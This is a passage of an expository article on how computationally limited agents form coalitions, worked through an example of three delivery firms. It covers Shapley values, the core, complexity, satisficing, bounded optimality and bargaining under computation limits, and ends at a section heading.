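# How agents with limited computation decide whether to cooperate

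## What an agent would have to work out before joining an alliance

An alliance, which game theorists call a coalition, is a group of agents that agree to act together. The agents may be people, companies, states, or computer programs negotiating for any of these. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of coalitions, offers exact answers to most of what an agent would want to know before joining one: who should work with whom, how much the joint work will earn, and how the members should share the earnings.

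An agent often can't work out those answers, because the calculation grows very fast with the number of agents. Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory, information or computation. Such an agent has to use truncation, which means stopping a calculation early or leaving part of it out to save resources. The amount of harm this does depends on what the agent leaves out, so it helps to have one case small enough to work through completely.

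### Three delivery firms

Suppose firms A, B and C deliver parcels in the same city. Each can run its own vans, or share vans and depots with one or both of the others. The value of an alliance S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure. A firm on its own counts as an alliance of one.

| Alliance | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 15 |

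The single-firm entries are also the fallback values, meaning what each firm gets if it makes no agreement at all.

A table like this assumes that what A and B earn together does not depend on what C does. In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) point out that this assumption fails when outsiders use up a resource that the alliance needs. If all three firms shared one loading bay, for example, v(AB) would depend on how busy C was. Sandholm and colleagues add that many real problems still fit the assumption. It also holds for the three firms here.

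Once the agents know these values, they have to choose a partition, also called a coalition structure, which divides all the agents into separate alliances. Three firms can be divided in five ways. If everyone stays alone, the total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Pairing B with C and leaving A alone also gives 10, because B and C gain nothing from each other. Pairing A with C gives 12, and pairing A with B gives 14. An alliance of all three gives 15, so it is the best partition, though only by 1.

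The largest alliance is not always the best one. The classical argument in its favor is that a merged group can, at worst, carry on as its parts did before. But Sandholm and colleagues point out that merging requires communication, may bring antitrust penalties, and creates a joint planning problem that may be harder than the separate ones. In the example, if planning routes for three fleets costs 2 more than planning for two, the alliance of all three nets 13, and A and B should leave C out.

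### Dividing the 15

In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) counts the Shapley value and the core among the most central ideas in the field. They concern different questions about how to divide the money.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each agent the average value it adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. If A joins first, it adds 4. If B joins next, the total rises from 4 to 12, so B adds 8. C joins last and adds 3. The other orders work the same way.

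| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 6.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 |

The exact shares are 40/6, 34/6 and 16/6, which add up to 15.

The core is the set of divisions that give every possible group of agents at least as much in total as it could earn by itself, so no group could do better by breaking away. The Shapley shares are in the core. Each firm gets more than it could earn alone. A and C together receive 9.33, compared with the 8 they could earn by themselves, and B and C receive 8.33, compared with 6. A and B receive 12.33, only slightly more than the 12 they could earn.

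B might still object that half of 12 is 6, which is more than 5.67. But A has no reason to accept 6 instead of 6.67. An equal split of the 15 would be worse, because it would give A and B 5 each, or 10 together, when they could get 12 on their own.

The core may be empty, and even when it isn't, the Shapley value may lie outside it. If every pair of firms were worth 12 and all three still 15, each pair would demand at least 12. Adding up the three demands counts every firm twice, so the total would have to be at least 18, and the core would be empty. Convexity guarantees that the Shapley value lies in the core. Roughly, it requires that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. With their original values, the three firms violate this condition, since C adds 4 to A alone but only 3 to A and B together, so someone has to check directly whether their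 Shapley value is in the core.

### Will the partners comply?

The core covers groups that leave openly, but not a partner who stays and takes its share without doing the work. The standard model for that risk is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose A and B have promised to carry each other's parcels, and each can quietly put its own parcels first. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, on a different scale from the alliance values above.

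| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and B can reason the same way, so two careful firms end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Whether they avoid this outcome depends on factors the table leaves out, such as penalties in the contract or the prospect of future dealings, and A has to assess those too.

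A can compare the offer with its fallback only after working out the numbers in the earlier steps. Its share is 6.67 if the others comply. Suppose a breach would leave it with 2, because it has already sold some of its vans. If p is the probability of compliance, joining is worth 6.67p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds the fallback of 4 when p is above roughly 0.43.

### How fast the work grows

With three firms all of this fits on a sheet of paper. It does not stay that way.

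| Agents | Alliances | Partitions | Orders of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 3,628,800 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 | about 1.3 trillion |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion | about 2.4 × 10^18 |

For n agents there are 2^n − 1 possible alliances, because each agent is either in or out and the empty group does not count. The number of partitions, or ways to divide all the agents into alliances, grows faster. Sandholm and colleagues count partitions by adding one agent at a time. The five partitions of firms A, B and C contain ten alliances in total. A fourth firm, D, can join any of those ten alliances or stand alone in any of the five partitions, so four firms have 15 partitions. Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for listing every partition at about 15 agents.

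Better methods avoid some of this. What A adds depends on who is already in the alliance, and the order in which they came is irrelevant. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership* (2004), accordingly write the Shapley value as a sum over groups:

share of agent i = (1/n!) × Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all groups that do not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. For firm A this gives (2×4 + 1×8 + 1×6 + 2×9)/6 = 40/6, as before. With 20 agents the sum has 524,288 terms for each agent, which a laptop can handle. An agent can also find the best partition without checking every one. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives the running time of exact dynamic programming, a method that solves small groups first and reuses the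 results, as proportional to 3^n. For 20 agents that is about 3.5 billion steps instead of 52 trillion partitions, though each extra agent triples the number of steps.

### Which parts are hard

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. If a salad's taste depends on how its ingredients combine, a bar with 30 ingredients offers 1,073,741,823 salads, and a diner who imagines one per second needs 34 years to find the best. Thirty firms have the same number of possible alliances. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed proof of "yes" that quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Most researchers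 believe that no tractable method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

Choosing the best partition is NP-hard in general. The difficulty of dividing the value depends on the kind of game, as Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) showed in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*. In their example, cities share the income from a highway network, where each road joins two cities and an alliance earns the income of the roads between its members. The Shapley value is easy to compute, since each city gets half the income of every road that touches it. But if some roads lose money, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given division falls outside the core, or whether the core is empty. If no road loses money, both questions are tractable.

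Voting games reverse the pattern. When an alliance wins 1 if its members hold a majority of the weighted votes and 0 otherwise, questions about the core are trivial, but computing the Shapley value is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Whether fairness or stability is harder to compute therefore depends on the game. Deng and Papadimitriou add that such results also depend on how the game is written down. If the input is already a table listing the value of each of the 2^n possible alliances, most of these questions take little time relative to the size of the table, but someone first has to fill in all 2^n entries.

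Working out the value of a single alliance may be the hardest part. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of carriers that pool trucks and delivery tasks, where finding that value means solving a vehicle routing problem, which is a hard optimisation problem. Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, ran experiments on routing data from five real dispatch centres, with instances too large for any agent of the time to solve optimally. They found that the best way to divide the agents into alliances, and the stability of that division, depended on the quality of the agents' algorithms and the price of computation. The number in the cell for ABC therefore depends on the firms' software as well as their routes.

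Hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular problem can be easier. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) studies agents that pool budgets for indivisible projects, such as municipalities paying for infrastructure. Finding one alliance's value can also be NP-hard in this setting, but the paper's method computes values only as its search requires them. On benchmark problems with 30 players, it came within 1% of a proven upper limit after computing 766 of roughly a billion values. With up to 16 players, it could prove that its solution was optimal.

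### Good enough, and best possible

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the general point in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), long before anyone proved these theorems. He saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity perform the computations that economic theory ascribes to them, and he proposed to study what they do instead. In his account, an agent considers only some of the options, sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory option it finds. His example is a person selling a house who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it, without having to know what later buyers would have paid.

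Simon called this satisficing, and the threshold an aspiration level. Suppose A sets its level at 6. It works out that it and B are worth 12 together and that an even split of the gain would give each of them 6, so it joins B. A has used three of the seven values in the table. It ends up 0.67 below its Shapley share, C stays alone, and the three firms together earn 14 when they could have earned 15. Whether A made a bad bargain depends on how much computation it would have needed to find the other four values.

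Accepting the first good enough option can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried a procedure of this sort on two chess positions and estimated that it cut the lines of play from about 10^24 to fewer than 100. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) compared it with simplifying the problem until the optimum can be computed. Firm A could pretend that all roads are straight and solve the routing exactly, or keep the real map and accept the first decent plan. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

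Satisficing provides no standard for judging the agent. An aspiration level of 6 worked tolerably for A, but satisficing doesn't explain why the level should be 6. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the program that makes the decisions. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it knows. No real machine can do this in a complicated world, because working out the action takes time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10^50 times as long as the clock allows and lose the game. Choosing the best amount of thought for each move doesn't solve the problem, because that choice also takes thought.

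The alternative is bounded optimality, which means running the program with the highest expected payoff on a given machine M. The expected payoff of a program l, written V(l, M, E), is averaged over a set of environments E according to their probabilities and includes any losses from delay. A bounded-optimal agent may sometimes choose a poor alliance, if the computation needed to avoid the mistake would reduce its payoff across all its decisions by more than the mistake does, so one bad choice of partner doesn't show that its method is bad.

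Some program always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality, but finding that program can be hard. Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for simple machines with tasks like sorting mail, but did not claim to know the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, still consider bounded optimality the best available goal for artificial agents. It is probably more useful for judging programs than for designing them.

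Limits on computation can even help agents cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, players with unlimited computation defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that mostly cooperative play becomes an equilibrium if both players are machines with few enough internal states relative to the length of the game.

### Not knowing and not having worked it out

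Simon (1955) named two limits together, "the access to information and the computational capacities" of real organisms, but they have different remedies. If A has never seen B's order book, it lacks information, and no amount of computing will supply the missing orders. If A has every address and van timetable but has not solved the routing problem, it lacks computation. The value of the alliance, v(AB), already follows from what A knows, so a faster computer would help A find it, but asking B for more information would not.

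The standard theory of rational choice allows a perfectly rational agent to be ignorant of the world, but assumes that it knows everything that follows from its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the effort of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

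In practice, uncertainty from missing data gets confused with uncertainty from unfinished computation. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) drops the usual assumption that alliance values are known and treats them as random quantities, which suits a firm that cannot foresee next month's orders. A firm that ran out of time to compute v(ABC), the value of an alliance between A, B and C, might also describe it as "somewhere between 13 and 17". The first firm could narrow its range with more data, but the second would need more computing.

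### Where the calculation can be cut

A can shorten every step. It can limit its total effort, which requires a rule for when to stop. It can ignore distant or unfamiliar partners, or value a sample of alliances and infer the rest. It can test a proposed division against only a few of the groups that might leave. When it predicts whether B will comply, it can assume B will act as it usually does and ignore that B is also predicting A. It can count only the next month's profits. It can also renew last year's contract without recalculating anything.

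Some of these cuts cause only small errors. Suppose A calculates values only for single firms and pairs, and estimates v(ABC) by adding the gains from pairing to the fallbacks. A and B gain 4 by pairing, A and C gain 2, and B and C gain nothing, so the estimate is 10 + 6 = 16. Sharing each gain equally, as with the highways, gives A 7, B 6 and C 3. Each share is a third of a unit too high, but the choice of partition is still right.

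Other cuts have no such limit. Sandholm and colleagues note that if even one alliance is left out, the best remaining partition can be arbitrarily far from the true optimum, because the missing alliance may be worth any amount. A search that covers enough of the alliances can restore a guarantee. An omission can also cause harm later, when the firms test a proposed split. Suppose C proposes an equal split of 5 each, and the firms test it without having valued AB. Each firm gets more than its fallback, A and C together receive 10 against the 8 they could earn as a pair, and B and C receive 10 against 6. The split passes every test they run, but it lasts only until A and B work out what they could earn without C.

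## Deciding how much to compute, and on which problem

Before firm A compares its possible partners, it has to decide how much effort to put into the comparison. Computing time costs money, and waiting can cost more if the vans have to leave in the morning. The value of computation is how much A can expect one more step of calculation to improve its choice. A should take the step if it costs less than that, and otherwise stop and act.

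Suppose A estimates that joining an alliance is worth 7 and staying out is worth 4. One more step of route planning has a 10% chance of revealing that joining is worth only 1, in which case A would stay out and get 4. The other 90% of the time, the estimate for joining rises to 7.67, because the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 7. A expects 7 without the step and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 7.67 = 7.3 with it. The step is therefore worth 0.3, which is the 10% chance multiplied by the 3 that A gains by staying out. A should take the step if the computation reduces its payoff by 0.2, but not if it reduces it by 0.5.

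By this measure, a computation has no value if it cannot change the decision, however much A learns from it. If the step could only move the estimate to 6 or 8, A would join either way. A can use the same test to decide whether to simulate a deal in full or follow a standing rule, and a language model that has to answer by a deadline faces the same choice.

*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) classifies a method that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 as myopic. A rule that values each step of computation only by its immediate effect can stop too early. Suppose A would get 11 from the alliance if the joint fleet can cover both the north and the south of the city efficiently, 7 if it can cover only one, and 3 if it can cover neither. Each half has an even chance of working out, and planning it takes one step, which reduces A's payoff by 0.1. A's estimate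 is again 7. Bad news about either half alone would lower the estimate to 5, which is still more than the 4 A would get by staying out. Since neither step could change A's decision on its own, a one-step rule stops at once. But a quarter of the time both halves go badly, and A would then gain 1 by staying out. If A plans the north first, and the south only after bad news, it gains an average of 0.25 from better decisions and loses an average of 0.15 to planning.

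### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A can stop when it likes only if its software has an answer ready at that moment. An anytime algorithm always has a usable answer and tends to improve it with time. An anytime route planner, for example, starts with any set of routes that delivers every parcel, then repeatedly swaps stops between vans and keeps the swaps that save mileage. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm contrast anytime algorithms with complete searches like branch and bound, which, as they run, tighten the limits on how good the best answer can be.

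A performance profile records how good the answer is likely to be after each amount of computation. For the joint plan of A and B, whose full value is 12, it might look like this:

| Steps of computation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the joint plan | 7.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 12 |

If each step costs 1, the firms should stop after three. The third step adds 1.5 and the fourth only 0.5.

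Real runs are less regular than this, and how a run has gone so far helps predict how it will continue. Suppose two runs have both reached 10 after two steps. One rose from 7.5, while the other reached 10 at the first step and then did not improve. The first is more likely to improve again. According to Larson and Sandholm, Eric Horvitz and Shlomo Zilberstein had mostly assumed that a run's future does not depend on its history. Zilberstein and Eric Hansen later took account of the quality a run had reached, but not how it got there.

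Larson and Sandholm use a tree instead. They run the algorithm on many past problems and record each run as a path, with a branch wherever runs diverged. Each branch's probability is the share of past runs that took it. An agent at some point in the tree considers only the branches beyond it, multiplies the value at each end by the probability of getting there, and adds the results. If A holds a plan worth 10, and 60% of similar runs went on to 11.5 while the rest stayed at 10, the expected value after another step is 10.9.

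A finer tree takes more past runs to fill. With ten levels of quality and five steps, there could be up to 100,000 different runs, so a firm with a few hundred past routing problems would have to group them coarsely.

### Reasoning about reasoning

All this is metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations are worth doing, and it takes computing time too. To value the next step, A has to estimate how likely each result is. A could first decide whether that estimate is worth making, but before that it could decide whether making that decision is worthwhile, and so on without end.

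In practice an agent stops the regress by doing the higher-level reasoning in advance. A can build its performance profiles from last year's routes and work out a stopping rule over the weekend, so that on a working night it only has to look up the answer. The work of preparing the rule is then spread over every decision that uses it. The same logic underlies bounded optimality, which applies to the whole program, including its stopping rule. A still has to decide by rough judgment how much effort to put into the rule, but a mistake there matters less if a crude rule already captures most of the gain.

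### When the cost of computing changes the best alliance

So far, A's options stayed the same while A thought about them. An alliance of delivery firms has to compute its routes to earn anything, so its computation changes the options. Suppose planning is free for a firm on its own, but costs 0.5 for a pair and 2 for all three. The alliance of all three then nets 13, while leaving C out gives a higher total of 13.5.

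Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents*, built a theory of alliances around this effect. Their agents can compute for as long as they like but pay for it, so each alliance weighs the quality of its solution against the cost of finding it. The costs in the example would arise if a pair's plan took one unit of computing, a plan for three took four, and each unit cost 0.5. Other prices give other answers:

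| Price per unit | All three together | A with B, C alone | Everyone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 5 | −5 | 9 | 10 |

The best partition changes when the price of computation passes 1/3 and again when it passes 4. A faster algorithm has the same effect as a lower price, so a software upgrade could bring C into the coalition.

The price also affects whether the partners stay. At 0.3 the alliance of all three is still the best, but the Shapley value gives C 2.27 and A and B together 11.53. A and B would leave, because they could earn 12 − 0.3 = 11.7 as a pair. A different division can hold the alliance together if C accepts between 2 and 2.1. At 0.5 no division can, because A and B would demand 11.5 and C would demand 2, and there is only 13 to share.

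In their routing experiment, Sandholm and Lesser tested groups of three, four and all five dispatch centres, with and without a limit on route length. With all five, the best partition paired two centres and left the other three working alone, whether or not the limit applied. In several of the games with three or four centres, the centres did best with no merger. These results are evidence against assuming that a larger alliance is better, though they come from one industry and from 1990s computers and algorithms.

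Sandholm and Lesser assumed that agents know in advance how well their algorithms will perform. They studied which alliances are best and stable, but not how each agent would choose to spend its computing time.

### Two firms and a deadline

How a firm spends its computing time affects its bargaining position as well as its plans. Computing a joint route leaves A less time to improve its own route, which it will have to use if the talks fail. Larson and Sandholm made the choice of how to divide computing time part of the game in their 2000 paper and in its journal version, *Bargaining with limited computation* (2001).

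Their model has two agents, each with an anytime algorithm and a fixed number of time steps. They can compute without penalty until the deadline, but not after it. At each step an agent can work on one of three problems: its own, the other agent's, or the joint one. The two work in parallel and cannot communicate. At the deadline one of them, the proposer, names the payment the other would receive from a joint plan. If the receiver accepts, they carry out the proposer's version of the joint plan and the proposer keeps the rest of its value. If the receiver refuses, each carries out the plan it has computed for itself, so an agent's fallback value depends on the computing it has done on its own problem.

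When both firms know that A will make the offer, B has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever A does. B works only on its own problem and accepts any offer at least as good as its fallback. A better plan for its own problem gives B more if the talks fail and raises the lowest offer it will accept if they succeed. Working on the joint plan would gain B nothing, because the firms will use A's version.

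A's choice is simple when the profiles are deterministic, so that both firms know in advance what any amount of computing will produce. A should spend all its time on the joint plan if

value of the joint plan − B's fallback > A's own fallback

and all its time on its own plan if the inequality goes the other way. Dividing the time gains nothing, since A will use only one of the two plans. The exception is a plan that has stopped improving, after which A can do what it likes with the remaining steps.

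Suppose each firm's fallback is to earn 4 alone. If A has four steps of computation and spends them all on the joint plan, the plan reaches a value of 12. A can then offer B 4 and keep 8, twice what it would earn alone. If A spent two of those steps on its own plan, the joint plan would reach only 10 and A would keep 6, so A spends all four on the joint plan. If A has only one step, the joint plan reaches 7.5, which would leave A 3.5 after paying B, less than it would earn alone. A therefore works alone, and the firms miss an alliance that four steps would have shown to be worth 12.

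A makes no mistake here. It selects the joint plan exactly when that plan is worth more than the two separate plans together, and the joint plan is worth 7.5 while the separate plans are worth 8. The loss comes from how the firms use their two computers. If they could split the joint routing problem and exchange results, they might find a joint plan worth more than 8 in the same time, but B has no reason to help with a plan whose profits go to A.

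### Computing on the partner's problem

When the profiles are uncertain, A may want to work on B's problem too. Suppose A has a joint plan worth 12 and only a rough plan of its own, worth 1. B's fallback is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. If A offers 4, it expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. If it offers 5, B always accepts and A gets 7. So A offers 4, and one time in ten B rejects an alliance that could have benefited both.

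If A knew B's fallback, it could offer 4 or 5 as needed and expect 7.9, which is 0.6 more than it expects without knowing. In the profile above, the fourth step on the joint plan adds only 0.5. So if one step on B's routing problem is enough to determine B's fallback, A should use the fourth step there instead.

Larson and Sandholm's auction paper uses the term strong strategic computation for computing on a rival's problem. Weak strategic computation means using knowledge of a rival's performance profile without working on the rival's problem. They found that agents may pay for strong strategic computation even in an English auction, where rivals' open bids provide information for free. In some types of auction, they also found, agents who pay for each step of computing have substantially different best strategies from agents who can compute for free up to a limit. An auction designer therefore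 has to know which kind of limit the agents face.

Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm that works backwards from the deadline to find the proposer's best sequence of steps. When the performance profiles are uncertain, the bound on its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Controlling a hard calculation optimally can therefore require another hard calculation, which an agent would have to do in advance. With deterministic profiles, the work grows with the square of the number of steps, even if the agents know only the probabilities of different deadlines.

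### When no fixed plan is stable

The clean results depend on the agents knowing who will make the offer. Larson and Sandholm showed that if the agents know only each one's chance of being the proposer, some games have no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) in which both follow a fixed plan of computation. These games have equilibria only in mixed strategies, where agents choose at random with certain probabilities.

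In a small example, two firms each have two steps of computation, and a coin toss at the deadline decides which one proposes. A firm can use one step to compute a plan for working alone, which is worth 4. Without that plan, it gets nothing on its own. The joint plan is worth 9 after one step and 10 after two. Each firm can therefore use one step on each plan, which gives it a fallback of 4 and a joint plan worth 9, or use both steps on the joint plan, which gives it no fallback and a joint plan worth 10. Neither firm can see what the other has done.

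If both firms split their time, the proposer offers 4 and keeps 5, so each averages 4.5. If A skipped preparing its fallback without B noticing, B would still offer 4 and A would keep 6 when it proposes, so A would average 5. But if B expects A to have no fallback, B will offer nothing, and A does better by preparing one. A's average then rises from 3 to 4.5 if B has split its time, and from 5 to 6.5 if B has not. So whatever the firms expect of each other, at least one has a reason to depart from what is expected of it.

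In the mixed equilibrium of this case, each firm splits its time with probability 0.8. If such a firm wins the toss, it offers 4 with probability 11/16 and nothing otherwise. A firm that has skipped its fallback always offers 4, because a refusal would leave it with nothing. Larson and Sandholm state that agents never need to randomise their offers in equilibrium, but here they do. Although both firms compute and bargain as well as they can against each other, the alliance fails one time in five, each time when a joint plan worth 9 is available and the separate plans are worth 8 in total.

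More rounds of talks do not solve the problem in Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, even though an early offer could reveal what a firm has found. The two sides take turns making offers, with one step of computing before each offer. In the paper's example, two dispatch centres receive their orders on Friday evening and need a route plan by Monday morning. In equilibrium, the agents compute without making offers until the first of their deadlines arrives, and the outcome is equivalent to that of the simpler game with one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

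### How much harm a small mistake does

Larson and Sandholm justify this elaborate method by claiming that, although rough methods of controlling computation may be acceptable for an agent on its own, any departure from the optimal method in games "can be catastrophic". They argue that if the recommended strategy is not quite the best one, an agent has a reason to use another, and the result for everyone may be far from what the designer wanted even if the two strategies are close. They repeat the claim in their later papers. The 2000 paper contains no theorem that bounds the damage and no experiment that measures it.

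The bargaining example supports them in one place. A has put all its time into the joint plan and has only a rough plan of its own, worth 1. It believes that B's fallback is worth 4, but the true figure is 4.1, so B refuses its offer of 4. A ends up with 1 instead of 7.9, and the two firms together earn 5.1 instead of 12. An error of 0.1 has cost A 6.9. However, an offer of 4.2 would have saved the alliance and cost A only 0.1 more than necessary.

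Elsewhere in the same example, small errors cause small losses. If the joint plan will reach 8.1 and A predicts 7.9, A wrongly works alone and loses 0.1. A's choice changes at the threshold, but the two options are worth almost the same there. The large loss comes from a refusal that A cannot undo when it has nothing else prepared. An agent with limited time should probably worry less about dividing its computing exactly optimally and more about what happens if the partner refuses.

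Having to pay for computation can change the incentives in an auction. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that knows what the item is worth to it can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the others do. Sandholm pointed out in 1996 that a bidder that has to pay to work out the value must also decide how much to compute. That decision depends on the other bidders, since a bidder that is sure to lose would waste the money.

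Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass generalised the point by subtracting from a player's payoff an amount that depends on the program the player uses. In their one-player example from *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), the player has to say whether a number is prime. Under standard theory, the player should give the right answer however much computation it takes, as with Savage's digit of π. With the deduction, the best strategy can change, and an equilibrium may not exist.

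Their example of the second problem is rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for randomising, say 0.01 when a win is worth 1. If your opponent plays all three moves with equal probability, every move earns you zero on average, so you do better to always play rock and avoid the penalty. Then your opponent should always play paper, you should switch to scissors, and so on, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Without the penalty, an equilibrium exists in all the computational games they consider.

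The charge of 0.01 destroys the exact equilibrium, a result that resembles the catastrophe Larson and Sandholm describe. But two players who keep randomising equally lose almost nothing, since neither could gain more than 0.01 by changing. The missing equilibrium is therefore a serious problem only for a designer who can't tolerate small incentives to deviate.

Small computing costs can also improve the outcome. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use their framework to explain why people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Suppose A and B face their parcel-carrying dilemma 100 times. B plays tit for tat, which means that it cooperates first and then copies A's previous move. A's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns it 5 instead of 3 in that round. To do this, A has to count the rounds. If counting costs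 more than the extra 2, A does better by playing tit for tat as well. Each firm then earns 300, compared with 100 if both always defected.

Other kinds of limitation can also remove an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, count as a limitation anything that keeps an agent from learning or playing its best strategy, from a robot's hardwired emergency stop to an approximation that a programmer chose to save time. One example is Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation. It always learns a single action for each situation, so it cannot learn to randomise, and in many games two Q-learners never reach stable strategies. Bowling and Veloso also prove that equilibria survive under certain kinds of limitation, and limited agents learn successfully in their experiments. Small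 errors can therefore be catastrophic, but the evidence does not show that they normally are, so a designer has to check the particular game.

### Thinking while the other side thinks

In Larson and Sandholm's first model, both firms compute until the same deadline, so neither controls how much time the other has to compute. In many negotiations, one side's delay gives the other more time. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, models this with a chess clock. While one player thinks, both prepare, but only that player's clock runs down.

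In Seven's example, the first player has up to four periods to think and can then make a safe move worth 0 or launch an attack worth 1 if the opponent has no defence. The attack takes four units of preparation, and the player completes two per period, so it is ready after two periods. The defence also takes four units. The opponent completes one for every period the first player spends thinking and one more on its own turn, so it will have a defence if the first player thinks for three periods or more. The attack therefore works only if the first player thinks for exactly two periods. Using all four would give the opponent time to prepare its defence.

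Seven's worked cases are contests, but the same trade-off can arise over an alliance. Suppose A is improving the joint plan while B, a slower planner than before, is improving its own:

| Steps before A makes its offer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the joint plan | 7.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 12 |
| B's fallback | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Left for A | 6.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |

The third step improves the joint plan by 1.5 but raises the minimum B will accept by 2, so A should make its offer after two steps, even though computing is free. Offering early helps A only if the vans leave as soon as B has answered. If B could refuse and keep planning until Monday, it would demand the 4 it expects to have by then, and A would gain nothing from the early offer. This is consistent with the alternating-offers model, in which the agents stay silent until the deadline.

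Seven also distinguishes choosing the best move from establishing that it is the best. Suppose a player is considering a risky move that the opponent can answer in 30 ways, any of which might refute it. Neither player has prepared, and each can examine five answers a minute. The opponent also examines answers during the first player's turn, and can continue during its own. If only direct examination can rule an answer out, the first player needs six minutes to examine all 30 and guarantee a verified choice. With four minutes, it may have to move after checking 20. The move it makes could still be the right one, and a player who finds a refutation early can stop at once and play safe.

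## Limiting which partners and alliances are considered

Firm A needs a way to choose which alliances to examine first, as well as a rule for when to stop computing. With three firms, it can examine all seven possible alliances. With 20 firms in the city, there are more than a million, so A needs a shorter list. It can ignore alliances above a certain size, examine only some of the partitions, rule out alliances using what it knows about the work, or take the first adequate offer. Each shortcut can leave out the best alliance, even if A values the remaining alliances correctly.

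### Capping the size of an alliance

In the 1990s Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus proposed algorithms that consider only alliances up to a fixed size. Among 20 firms, only 210 alliances have one or two members, and 1,350 have three or fewer. For any fixed cap, the number of alliances to consider grows as a fixed power of the number of agents instead of doubling with each new agent. A cap makes most sense where the costs of merging keep large alliances unprofitable.

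With alliances capped at two members, the three delivery firms never calculate the value of ABC. The best partition they can find pairs A with B and leaves C alone, for a total of 14 instead of 15. They can recover the missing 1 by applying the cap again after each merger. Once A and B act as a single firm, joining with C counts as a pair and raises the total to 15.

Now suppose the firms have no other business, and the city offers a contract worth 15 to any group that can serve every district, which takes all three fleets. A firm on its own is worth 0, and so is any pair. If groups are capped at two firms, the firms earn nothing. Merging in steps doesn't help, because A and B gain nothing from the first merger.

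*An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents* (Rahwan and Jennings, 2007) reports that Shehory and Kraus could guarantee a solution within a logarithmic factor of the best one that respects the cap, though it may be any distance from the best one overall. A can catch the failure in this example by also valuing the alliance of everyone, which adds a single entry to the list. That check is less reliable with 20 firms. If a contract needs seven of them and every extra member adds costs, the alliance of all 20 may look worthless too.

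### Searching some of the partitions

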